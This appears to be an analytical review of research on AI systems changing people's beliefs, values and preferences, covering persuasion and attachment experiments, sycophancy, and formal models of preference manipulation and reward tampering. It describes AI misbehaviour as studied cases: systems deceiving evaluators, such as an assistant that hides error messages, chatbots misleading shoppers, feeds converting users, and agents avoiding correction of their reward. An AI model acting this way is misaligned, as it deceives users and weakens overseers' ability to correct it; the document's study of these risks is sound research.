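The largest experiments with people are about political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models. In the treatment groups, the model argued for a position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. Depending on the version, GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. In the experiment with a follow-up, 36–42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later.

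These results are strong evidence of lasting influence, but most of the change may have been in beliefs. Someone who comes to believe that a policy will create jobs can start to support it without valuing jobs more. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence increased its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling it to frame arguments in terms of people's moral values made it less persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so an obvious next test is to correct the false claims and see how much of the shift remains.

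Hackenburg and colleagues also deliberately selected replies for their effect on people's opinions. They used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far each reply would change the listener's opinion, then had other models send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidate replies. This increased the effect of two open models by 2.3 points on average. A system trained on approval isn't explicitly rewarded for changing opinions, but it will learn to change them if people approve of answers that have changed their minds.

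People may agree with a statement without being willing to act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour in experiments that measured both attitudes and actions, such as signing a petition. A signature is better evidence than a rating that the influence matters outside the survey, but new information can affect both.

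Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in their title, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. A chatbot then argued for leniency about acts they had rated above 5 and for strictness about acts they had rated below 5. For the control scenarios, a second chatbot discussed non-moral matters. Forty-seven participants returned after two weeks.

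When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Among the 26 people in the analysis of both directions, arguments for strictness raised the average from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 at the follow-up. Ratings of the control scenarios barely changed. However, both shifts were towards the middle, where extreme ratings tend to move anyway when people answer again. The control scenarios are a weak check on this because their average rating was already near the middle. Teng and colleagues report extra analyses that ruled out this explanation, but matching control scenarios to the others by initial rating would be more convincing.

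Even if the effect is real, participants rated the same scenarios again, so they may only have remembered good arguments about those cases. The chatbot's overall effect on how severely they would punish the offender disappeared within two weeks. The study shows only that participants changed their judgments of familiar cases. To meet Bowles's test that a new preference carries over to other situations, it would have needed new scenarios or decisions in which participants had something to lose.

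Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly, with a standard questionnaire about what matters to people in life. Two hundred Americans wrote advice on three real dilemmas and completed the questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma, some talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and others read fixed, AI-written text. The researchers told the models to help people think without recommending anything, and named no values in the instructions.

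People who had a conversation gave more weight to personal interests such as achievement, relative to values that concern other people, than those who read the fixed text. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. It was close to zero after the next dilemma, which everyone answered without AI. Without that third measurement, the trial would have looked like evidence that a ten-minute chat changes people's values. Rahman and colleagues instead distinguish a person's lasting hierarchy of values from the priorities active at a given moment. A temporary shift can still matter, since someone may take a job or end a relationship while it lasts, and a developer who collects ratings during that time will record the shifted priorities as what the user wants.

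### Experiments on attachment

People's feelings about a system can take weeks to develop, so studies of single conversations may miss them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, whose behavior ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

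In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Over the same weeks, people felt increasingly sad at the end of conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warmer versions. By the end, people who had used those versions were also about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. A separate group who had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from short interactions, which developers typically use for training, overestimate how much people will like a warm model in the long run.

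Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm model, so a trial that compared only the warmest and coldest versions would have underestimated how much a warm model can increase it. Wanting more AI companionship also doesn't establish that people value it more. Using the warmer versions increased people's belief that AI can be conscious by about 5 points, and that belief may lead someone to want AI companionship. Daily use may also have formed a habit. The final measurements were taken at the end of the four weeks, so they can't show how much of the wish would remain after a month without the model.

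Sycophantic models may also change how people feel about interacting with each other. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and others used no AI. People usually preferred to discuss such matters with friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic AI than among those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic AI's users were also less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with others.

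Those two differences are small, about 0.2 standard deviations each, and they measure the effect of sycophancy rather than the effect of using AI compared with not using it. The lower satisfaction has at least two explanations. People may have begun to hold their friends to a higher standard of understanding, so that they would rate the same conversation lower than before. Or the conversations may have become worse, for instance because people put less into them, which could lower the ratings without any change in standard. Asking participants to rate the same recorded conversations before and after the three weeks would help distinguish these explanations.

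The loop could sustain itself if people choose the systems that affect them in this way. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that sycophantic answers made people feel more in the right, by about 1.1 points on the rating scale. They also made people half a point less willing to repair the relationship and half a point more likely to say they would use the AI again. Developers who train on these choices will get a more sycophantic model, whether or not anybody's values have changed.

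### Deployed products

Evidence from products in everyday use mostly concerns the models, not their users. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour increased by almost 1 point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about midway in warmth between their neutral and moderately warm versions. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's own account of a deployed model whose behaviour got worse because training gave too much weight to short-term feedback. These findings make it more plausible that models influence users, but neither measures that influence.

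Outside researchers can randomize who starts using a product. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a three-week experiment in which people either chatted with Replika, a companion app, or did an activity without AI. Such a trial tests a real product on newcomers, who may respond differently from people who sought it out years ago. People who have never used AI this way are also getting hard to find. A third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used it for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. People in a control group can also use another chatbot at home.

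A company could run a better test by delaying a feature for randomly chosen users, measuring both groups' choices outside the product, and following up with them after a break. None of the studies described here did this with a live product. The usual product test compares a new version with the old one, so it measures only the effect of the update, not any influence the old version already had on both groups.

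The usual measure of success can also improve because of the influence the test should detect. In the two-topic example, the chance that a random article from the feed matches the topic the user would pick rises from 50% at the start to 64% after four rounds. A product team tracking this figure would conclude that the app had learned to serve her better.

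## Does putting preferences in the state rename manipulation as learning?

If a system can change what people want, a model that leaves their wants out of the state will misread the system's own effects. The obvious repair is to put them in. Let θ stand for whatever about a person affects how she evaluates things, and enlarge the state from s to (s, θ). One reward function then covers every case:

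R((s, θ), a) = how much a person in condition θ values action a in situation s

When preferences are part of the state, R never changes. If the user of the two-topic app comes to prefer A, she has moved to a new state, just as the commuter does when she leaves her bicycle at the office. The transition probabilities describe how tastes develop, so a planner can predict that a beginner will come to enjoy chess, or that a diet will get easier after the first month. Standard algorithms work unchanged. Becker and Murphy modeled smoking in much the same way.

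A large enough state makes the fixed-reward assumption impossible to test, as in the example of the commuter's dated log. The other objection to putting preferences in the state is moral. If a person's tastes are part of the state, changing them is just another state transition. A system that talks someone into an obsession and then caters to it will appear to have learned what that person likes.

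### Dynamic-reward decision processes

To examine this, Carroll and colleagues use their *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, in which the system's actions can change the person's condition θ as well as the situation. Each possible θ has its own reward function R_θ.

Each R_θ in this family can score any step, including one that takes place while the person is in a different condition. The single function R((s, θ), a) leaves out those scores, because it scores an action only from the person's viewpoint at the time. For example, a sober man has firm views about what his friends should do with his car keys when he is drunk, but the enlarged state scores that moment only by the drunk man's preferences.

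A policy is optimal for θ if it earns the highest expected total reward when R_θ scores every step. If no policy is optimal for every condition the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step. Doing nothing leaves him as he was, or returns him to it. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

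| Evaluator | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Changed Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob doesn't want to see this material even if he becomes a believer, while changed Bob wants to see it even if he loses his faith.

Now let whoever Bob is at each moment do the scoring. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories costs 100 at the first step, while he is still himself, and earns 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100(H − 2). At two steps that is 0 against 20, so the system leaves him alone. At three it is 100 against 30, and the system converts him. Other choices of evaluator give different answers. For ten steps the totals are:

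| Whose scores count | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |
| Original Bob throughout | 100 | −1,000 |
| Changed Bob throughout | −1,000 | 1,000 |

The reward R((s, θ), a) reproduces the top row. A planner that maximizes it will convert Bob, and its records will show his satisfaction rising from 10 to 100 per step.

A stronger initial objection would only delay the point at which influence scores higher. If original Bob scored his first conspiracy video at minus one million, influencing him would still score higher from 11,113 steps on, or about three years at ten steps a day. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for problems with no randomness and a change that nobody can undo. If the person's long-run average score could be higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, and the system plans far enough ahead,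 then every optimal policy makes the change.

One argument for scoring by the current self is that Bob at noon is the one who lives through noon, so perhaps his evaluation should count, and changed Bob is having a wonderful time. But adding up the scores assumes that 100 from changed Bob and 10 from original Bob are on the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute even for one person at two times. A defender may answer that if original Bob minded so much, he would have given a lower number. Over ten steps, that number would have to be below −800. If changed Bob can adjust his score too and doubles it to 200, original Bob has to go below −1,700, and so on without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

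In another of their examples, neither self wants the influence:

| Evaluator | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original self | 5 | 0 |
| Changed self | 25 | 20 |

The original and changed selves both prefer, by 5 points, that the system do nothing. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50. Influencing the person nine times and then stopping earns 0 on the first step, 20 on each of the next eight, and 25 on the last, for a total of 185. The system therefore acts against the preference of both selves because the changed self gives both actions higher scores.

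Someone fitting a reward model to comparisons can recover the 5-point difference but not those extra 20 points. If 20 is subtracted from both of the changed self's scores, the model fits every comparison equally well, but the incentive to influence disappears. Rafailov and colleagues showed that such a constant is harmless in training on single answers. But when a system plans over many steps and can move people from one condition to another, the constant determines whether it does so. With comparisons alone, the constant's value comes from the fitting procedure rather than from anything the person chose.

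### A fixed reward for any objective

A defender of the enlarged state could accept all this and blame the particular R. A designer doesn't have to score by the current self, and under a better function over an enlarged state, the optimal policy might leave Bob alone. That is true, and Carroll and colleagues prove a very general version of it. For any rule U that assigns a number to a complete history, including every condition the person passed through, there is an ordinary Markov decision process with one fixed reward function and exactly the same optimal policies.

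The construction enlarges the state to record everything that has happened so far. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals U for the whole history. A policy then gets the same total in the new problem as U gave it in the old one. For ten steps of conspiracy theories, a designer who scores by the current self sets the final reward to 800, while one who scores by original Bob sets it to −1,000. Both designers use a single fixed reward over an enlarged state, but their systems do opposite things.

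The state often has to include much less than the full history. Scoring by Bob's current preferences requires only the current θ, and scoring by his original preferences requires only a record of what those were.

The theorem preserves the fixed-reward assumption mathematically but makes it uninformative. Any objective can be written as one fixed reward over an enlarged state, so that requirement gives no reason to choose one objective over another. Carroll and colleagues describe a dilemma. On one reading, enlarging the state means scoring each step by the person's condition at that step, which is the rule that converted Bob. On the other, it leaves open whose scores to use, and the designer still has to choose.

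Even the reading that gives a definite answer depends on a convention, because a step can change the person, and either the earlier or the later version of him could score it. When the system first shows Bob a conspiracy theory, the step is worth −100 to Bob as he was before it and 100 to Bob as he is afterward. If the later Bob does the scoring, influence gets a reward of 100 at every step, including the first. Programmers normally choose by taste whether to write a reward as a function of the old state or the new one, but here choosing the new state removes the only period in which the system would have left Bob alone.

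### The personal trainer

Carroll and colleagues use their third example to argue that a designer can't find the right objective by studying the decision process itself. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which would leave her energized, or do nothing, which would leave her tired.

| Evaluator | Do nothing | Nudge |
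|---|---|---|
| Tired Diana | 10 | −100 |
| Energized Diana | −100 | 100 |

When she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired, although she knows she won't want it then.

Diana's case has the same numbers and transitions as Bob's, and only the labels differ. Yet many people who would leave Bob alone would want the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right about both, any rule based only on the numbers and transitions must get at least one case wrong, because it treats the two alike. Scoring by the current self favors both nudging Diana and converting Bob, while scoring by the original self favors leaving both alone.

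The argument depends on our intuitions about Diana, and Carroll and colleagues are not sure of theirs. Their table marks the nudge as hard to assess and doing nothing as roughly acceptable, since a trainer that pesters a tired woman may be failing to respect her autonomy. A reader with the same doubts can substitute a man who dreads being treated for his fear of flying but is glad of the treatment afterwards, because the argument needs only one pair of cases with the same mathematics and different right answers.

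No two real cases would have exactly the same numbers, surely, but the differences would help only if they tracked whether the influence was acceptable. A fitted reward reflects how strongly people object or approve. There is no reason to expect it to reflect whether they were misled, exhausted or persuaded by good evidence, unless somebody puts those facts in the state.

### Perceived and true outcomes

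Beliefs need separate treatment because they can change while the person's values stay fixed. Suppose a shopper values a working television at 2, an 8K screen at 6 more, and good speakers at 3 more. A shop's chatbot can sell her a plain television, worth 2 to her, or one with good speakers, worth 5. If the chatbot falsely tells her that the plain one has an 8K screen, she believes it is worth 8.

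If the state includes the buyer's beliefs and each purchase is scored by what she thinks she got, the lie is worth 3 more than honest advice (8 − 5 = 3). Scoring by what she actually got makes it worth 3 less (2 − 5 = −3). Stigler and Becker's account of advertising also used perceived amounts, which was good enough for predicting sales.

In this example, the shopper's earlier and later selves agree. She wanted an 8K screen before the conversation and still wants one after it, and she would reject the perceived score herself if she knew the facts. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a designer who models beliefs separately could evaluate everything as the person would under correct beliefs. This is still a value judgment, and it needs care with experiences that people want for their own sake. Someone at a magic show gets what she paid for *because* she is deceived. But for televisions, savings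 accounts and medical advice, few people would choose to have their outcomes scored by what they had been led to believe.

A longer horizon helps only if the shopper discovers the lie soon enough. Suppose she rates her television every week of its life. After honest advice she gives it a steady 5, but after a lie she gives it 8 until she discovers the truth and 2 afterwards. Lying then earns more total reward than honesty if she believes the lie for more than half of the television's life, which includes the case where she never discovers it.

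Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested something close to this. They trained two versions of a shopping chatbot using feedback from a simulated customer, itself a language model. The customer compared conversations right after they ended for one version, but for the other it first learned whether the purchase had met its requirements. Two hundred people, split evenly between the versions, then shopped for items with assigned requirements, such as 8K resolution. They rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning what they had bought.

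| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for an item that failed the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable item, it was the lowest price of any suitable item divided by the price paid. The regret rate came from asking buyers whether they would keep the item or return it.

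A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equal, or slightly preferred the one that misled people. Liang and colleagues assigned each participant's requirements, so they could calculate true utility exactly. This makes the experiment a clean test of false beliefs, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be for people spending their own money on things they chose.

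The chatbot could not improve the simulated outcomes through persuasion, because they depended on facts about the product and not on the conversation. But asking people afterwards works only because their values stay the same. It would not protect Bob, because by the time he is asked, he is a conspiracy theorist and gives the system 100 for everything it showed him.

### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

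*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what standard training on human feedback does when the evaluator can't see everything. It assumes a single evaluator with a fixed reward function, so none of its results depend on changing preferences. The evaluator sees a partial record of what the system did, forms a belief about what happened, and compares records by their expected reward under that belief. If training ignores the evaluator's limited view, the system learns to maximize how good its behaviour *looks*.

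One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 to the user, a reported failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and no attempt 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. An assistant that reports errors is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 on average, and the user estimates its value correctly. If the assistant hides errors, a failed attempt leaves a blank log. The user thinks a blank log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt, so she values it at −3. She therefore estimates that the hiding assistant is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5, when it is really worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. Training picks the assistant that hides errors because she rates it higher. It would pick the one that reports them only if she thought a blank log had more than an 83% chance of meaning a hidden failure.

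Lang and colleagues prove that this type of result is unavoidable whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best. If J is a policy's true average worth and J_obs is its apparent average worth, then the gap J_obs − J equals the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the system minus the average amount by which she underestimates it. A policy that looks best but is not truly best has a higher J_obs and a lower J than one that is truly best but does not look best, so its gap is larger. The evaluator must therefore either overestimate it more, which they call *deceptive inflation*, or underestimate it less despite its lower true worth, which they call *overjustification*. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same record.

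They compare overjustification, the less familiar failure, to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how hard she has worked, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Her adviser is better informed, but her research suffers.

Including the evaluator's beliefs in the model reduces the problem but does not always eliminate it. In the installation example, a success looks the same to the evaluator whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so her feedback depends only on an average of her values for the two kinds of success. If she thinks them equally likely, valuing both at 10 produces the same feedback as valuing success at 20 with suppression and 0 without. A learner that infers the second pair of values will hide errors even though it models her beliefs perfectly. In four small tests with a simulated evaluator, ordinary training never found the best policy,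 while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck.

### How the current evaluation becomes the score

Putting preferences in the state does not rename manipulation as learning, because it is a neutral way to describe changes such as Bob's conversion. The designer does the renaming by measuring success with an evaluation that the system can influence. In the two examples, these evaluations are Bob's judgment under whatever preferences he currently has and the value the shopper thinks she received.

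Designers seldom choose this deliberately, because the data determines the score, as when a recommender is trained on clicks. Carroll and colleagues point out that if users of a chatbot rate every reply, training to maximize the sum of the ratings over a conversation comes close to scoring by the current self. If users rate whole conversations when they end, training comes close to scoring everything by the final self. This leaves the system even more room to influence users, because nobody records what they thought at the start. Bob, for example, would give the system 100 after a one-step conversation.

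*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same diagnosis. It says dynamic-reward processes treat preference change as something to control rather than as noise, but alignment remains underdetermined until somebody decides which of a person's changing preferences should count.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user had a higher share of thumbs-up than conversations in general, and this held for every type of disempowerment studied. The ratings covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. People who want something badly may be more likely both to rate a conversation highly and to hand over their judgment. The finding is a reason to check such ratings before using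 them as the score, but it doesn't establish that the flagged behaviour caused the approval.

### The best case for the enlarged state

Defenders of the enlarged state can reply that manipulation can be told apart from learning only if preferences are part of the state. When a system discovers that Bob already likes conspiracy theories, its estimate of θ changes but θ does not, whereas converting him changes θ itself. A fixed-reward model represents both as a revised estimate of the same reward, which is the confusion that critics complain of. Putting θ in the state separates the two events, and a randomized holdout can then provide evidence about which one occurred. Any rule that penalizes or forbids some kinds of influence also has to refer to θ.

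Modelling beliefs can also turn misleading feedback into useful evidence. In an early experiment, raters watching a video of a simulated robot hand sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and rewarded the wrong movement. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting such feedback according to what the rater believed she saw. If she thought the hand had grasped the ball, her approval is evidence that she values grasping.

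The same step would fix the television example, in which the shopper gave 8 to a plain television that she believed had an 8K screen. A learner that attributes the rating to the television she actually bought infers that she loves plain televisions. With the fix, the learner attributes the rating to the television she believed she bought, infers that a television with an 8K screen is worth 8 to her, and searches for a real one.

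In Lang and Forré's model, a rater judges by features, such as the screen and the speakers. Her feedback is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly she believes the feature is present. The feedback determines the true value of every possible outcome if her beliefs about the things she is shown vary enough to cover every possible combination of features. If the shopper had only rated televisions that she thought had both an 8K screen and good speakers, or neither, a learner could infer that the two together are worth 9 to her, but not how much each is worth.

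The method also needs a good model of what people believe, and Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody has even a list of the features people use. They suggest that the internal representations of large AI models might serve as a substitute, as long as a linear translation connects them to the human features. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this. In earlier work, however, Lang and colleagues proved that if feedback would determine the values exactly given correct beliefs, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

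A richer state can answer part of the argument from Bob and Diana. Their decision processes matched because the description left out that conspiracy theories are usually false, which most people would mention first. If the state recorded whether Bob's new beliefs were true, the two cases would differ, and a designer could score Bob's case by how he would judge the material if he knew the facts. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that anyone could elicit everything relevant in practice.

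But some influence involves no false beliefs. A feed could show an occasional viewer nothing untrue and still turn her into someone who spends four hours a day on celebrity gossip. She knows what she is watching and for how long, and she now thinks the time is well spent, although a year ago she would have been appalled. Scoring by true outcomes can't settle her case, because her past and present selves agree on the outcomes but not on their worth.

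## Rules for telling learning from manipulation

A designer who lets rewards change needs a rule for which changes count as learning. Researchers have proposed several, and three imaginary systems help to compare them. A tutor teaches a pupil who dislikes algebra until she enjoys it. A writing assistant overpraises a novelist's weak drafts until he thinks they are good and no longer wants criticism. A news feed shows a reader only true stories, chosen to hold her attention, and over a year her main concern shifts from schools to crime. Most people would approve of the tutor and object to the writing assistant, but they would disagree about the news feed.

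### Scoring by the initial reward

The simplest rule scores every step by the reward function the person had at the start, θ₀:

maximize the expected sum of R_θ₀(s, a) over all steps

One rule permits any influence whose results the person's original self likes. This seems to remove the system's motive for manipulation, because preferences it creates later never count.

The drawback is that the system locks in the preferences it first learns. If Bob already believes conspiracy theories when his AI system learns his preferences, the system keeps showing them to him, and if he stops believing them, it persuades him to believe them again. Refitting the reward model periodically may not help because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a person whose preferences the system has kept the same will express those preferences again.

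The rule can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to protect. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he would hate life as a poet. If policies are scored by his original ambition, the best one is to make him a poet and keep him one, even though he then rates his life at −10 per step. Derek's willingness to be unhappy might justify this, but the assistant would do the same if he rated his life at −1,000, because his current ratings have no effect on the score.

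In another example, a man aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. An assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious about dehydration, which raises his aim to three. His original self rates this as a complete success, at 0 rather than −1, but his anxious new self rates the same day at −5.

### The no-influence baseline

People's preferences develop without AI systems too, so a designer can score each step by the preferences the person would have had by then if the system had done nothing:

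maximize the expected sum, over all steps t, of Σ P(θₜ = θ | no influence) × R_θ(s, a)

The inner sum runs over every condition θ the person might have reached on her own. This lets her outgrow old views, but gives the system no credit for helping her develop in ways she wouldn't have alone.

Suppose an algebra lesson is worth 10 to a pupil who enjoys algebra and −2 to one who doesn't, while an hour of games is worth 1 to either. Without a tutor, the pupil has a 20% chance of coming to enjoy algebra. Under the baseline, a lesson is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−2) = 0.4, less than an hour of games, so the tutor offers games. If good teaching would raise the chance to 90%, a lesson would eventually be worth 8.8 on average to the pupil, but the baseline calculation still uses 20%.

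The baseline also fails to rule out harmful influence. Without the assistant, Derek would never become a poet or lose his ambition, so his baseline preferences are his original ones, and the assistant still makes him miserable. The baseline permits clickbait too. In Carroll and colleagues' example, users who trust a site initially rate clickbait above ordinary news, then become disillusioned. Users who had seen only news would still trust the site, so the baseline scores every piece of clickbait as if nobody had yet been disappointed by it.

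A stricter rule forbids departures from the baseline altogether. The system may maximize the person's current reward, but only if

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | the system's policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | no influence)

In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, this condition leaves inaction as the only choice. The tutor would have to keep the pupil's chance of enjoying algebra at exactly 20%. The condition also has a loophole, because it compares probabilities and not individuals. If the model treats pupils as interchangeable, a tutor could win over some who would have disliked algebra and put off an equal number who would have liked it. The distribution would match the baseline even though the tutor had changed many pupils.

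Both versions also need a definition of doing nothing, which raises the same problem as choosing what a holdout group gets.

### Agreement among possible selves

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that allows beneficial influence without deciding whose preferences are right. A policy passes if every version of the person that the system could bring about would like it at least as much as inaction:

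expected total of R_θ under the policy ≥ expected total of R_θ under inaction, for every reachable θ

Among the policies that pass, the designer picks one that can't be improved for any version of the person without becoming worse for another. The designer compares policies on each version's own scale and never adds scores across versions, so the rule doesn't need the disputed assumption that the scales are comparable.

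The rule's drawback is its caution. It protects original Bob, who loses 110 points at every step in which the system shows him conspiracy theories. But it also bars Diana's personal trainer from ever nudging her, because tired Diana loses just as much from every nudge. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. *Constructive Alignment* objects that inaction always satisfies the rule. Inaction does always pass the comparison with inaction, but it would fail the second step if every self preferred some other policy.

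A less obvious problem is that the reachable selves include everyone the system *could* turn the person into, however unlikely it is to do so. Suppose a pupil wants algebra lessons now and would be glad of them afterwards. A tutor could humiliate her so badly that she never wanted to see a teacher again. A good tutor will never do this, but the objection of the pupil she would have become is still enough to block the lessons. The rule therefore becomes more restrictive as a system gains more ways to change people.

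Unanimous approval doesn't guarantee that influence is harmless either. All versions of the man with the water target would rather he drank two units than one, so making him anxious passes the unanimity test. His anxious self suffers, but the anxiety affects his ratings of both outcomes equally, so it cancels when he compares them. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess.

### Learning a reward the system can't influence

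A system that is still learning what someone wants can also steer what it learns. Such a learning process is called *riggable*. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as her goal. She can expect a reward of 10 if her goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. If she knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she will ask her mother. She would do so even if asking her mother lowered her reward by 1 whichever goal she had, because 9 is still more than 1.

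A process is *unriggable* if the reward function the agent ends up with, averaged over everything it might observe, is the same whatever it does. This condition still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals without swapping the sides. Each goal has a 50% chance either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, since losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

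Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A process is *uninfluenceable* if

P(R | history) = Σ P(R | environment) × P(environment | history)

where the sum runs over every environment the agent might be in. Each environment fixes the probability of each reward function, and all the agent's actions can do is reveal which environment it is in. If the child's parents always agree, her question qualifies, because either parent's answer reveals the same fact. If they answer independently, it doesn't. Consider the environment in which her mother would say "banker" and her father "doctor". Asking her mother would have to reveal that banking is certainly the right goal there, and asking her father that it certainly isn't.

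They also trained simple agents on a grid with the two parents, some money and a stethoscope, and defined the mother's answer as correct. When the parents answered independently, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was nearer. It expected a reward of 5.2, but its true reward averaged 2.45. An agent designed to follow the mother's answer averaged 5.0. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking. Without asking, it gave each goal a probability of one half, so it went for the money, expecting a reward of 4.9 but receiving a true reward of −0.1.

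A designer can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having it learn about a counterfactual. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, an agent is told to maximize whatever reward somebody *would have* written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own note in the envelope, but this gives it no information about what that person would have written.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study the same danger in agents that can alter their own reward function or the feedback that trains it. In their example, the intended task is to collect diamonds, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, and a visit to the user corrects it. An ordinary agent rewrites its reward function to count both, then collects both. A second design scores the future by the current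 reward function:

maximize the sum of R(sₜ; θ_now), not of R(sₜ; θₜ)

If this agent foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user or tamper, and it ends up collecting diamonds.

These guarantees depend on there being a right answer that the agent can't change. Everitt and colleagues consider agents learning "a fixed, intended task". When a tutor changes what a pupil enjoys, what she enjoys in June depends on the tutor's actions, so it can't be the target of an uninfluenceable process. The target could instead be what she enjoyed in January or what she would have enjoyed without the tutor, but these are the initial reward and the no-influence baseline again, and they fail in the same cases as before.

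Everitt and colleagues' guarantees for agents that score by the current reward function also assume that this function doesn't directly affect the rest of the world. This is reasonable for a file on a computer but not for a person's preferences, because people act on what they want. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, designers would have to settle much of what the system should learn from, and how, before switching it on.

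### Removing the incentive to change preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to ensure that a system gains nothing by changing people's preferences, whichever preferences are best. They call part of a situation *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm deliberately. Political beliefs are one of their examples. The system then scores each action a by

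U(a, Z as it would be after a default action)

Here U is the total reward and Z is the delicate part. The action's effects on everything else count, but any reward from changing Z doesn't.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a man is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him in. An agent that treats the man's position as delicate evaluates the short path as if he were still standing there, finds it worthless and takes the long one. If the man falls in by accident, though, the agent takes the short path because he is no longer in the way. Similarly, a recommender could follow changes in its users' tastes without having any reason to cause them, which avoids the crudest form of lock-in.

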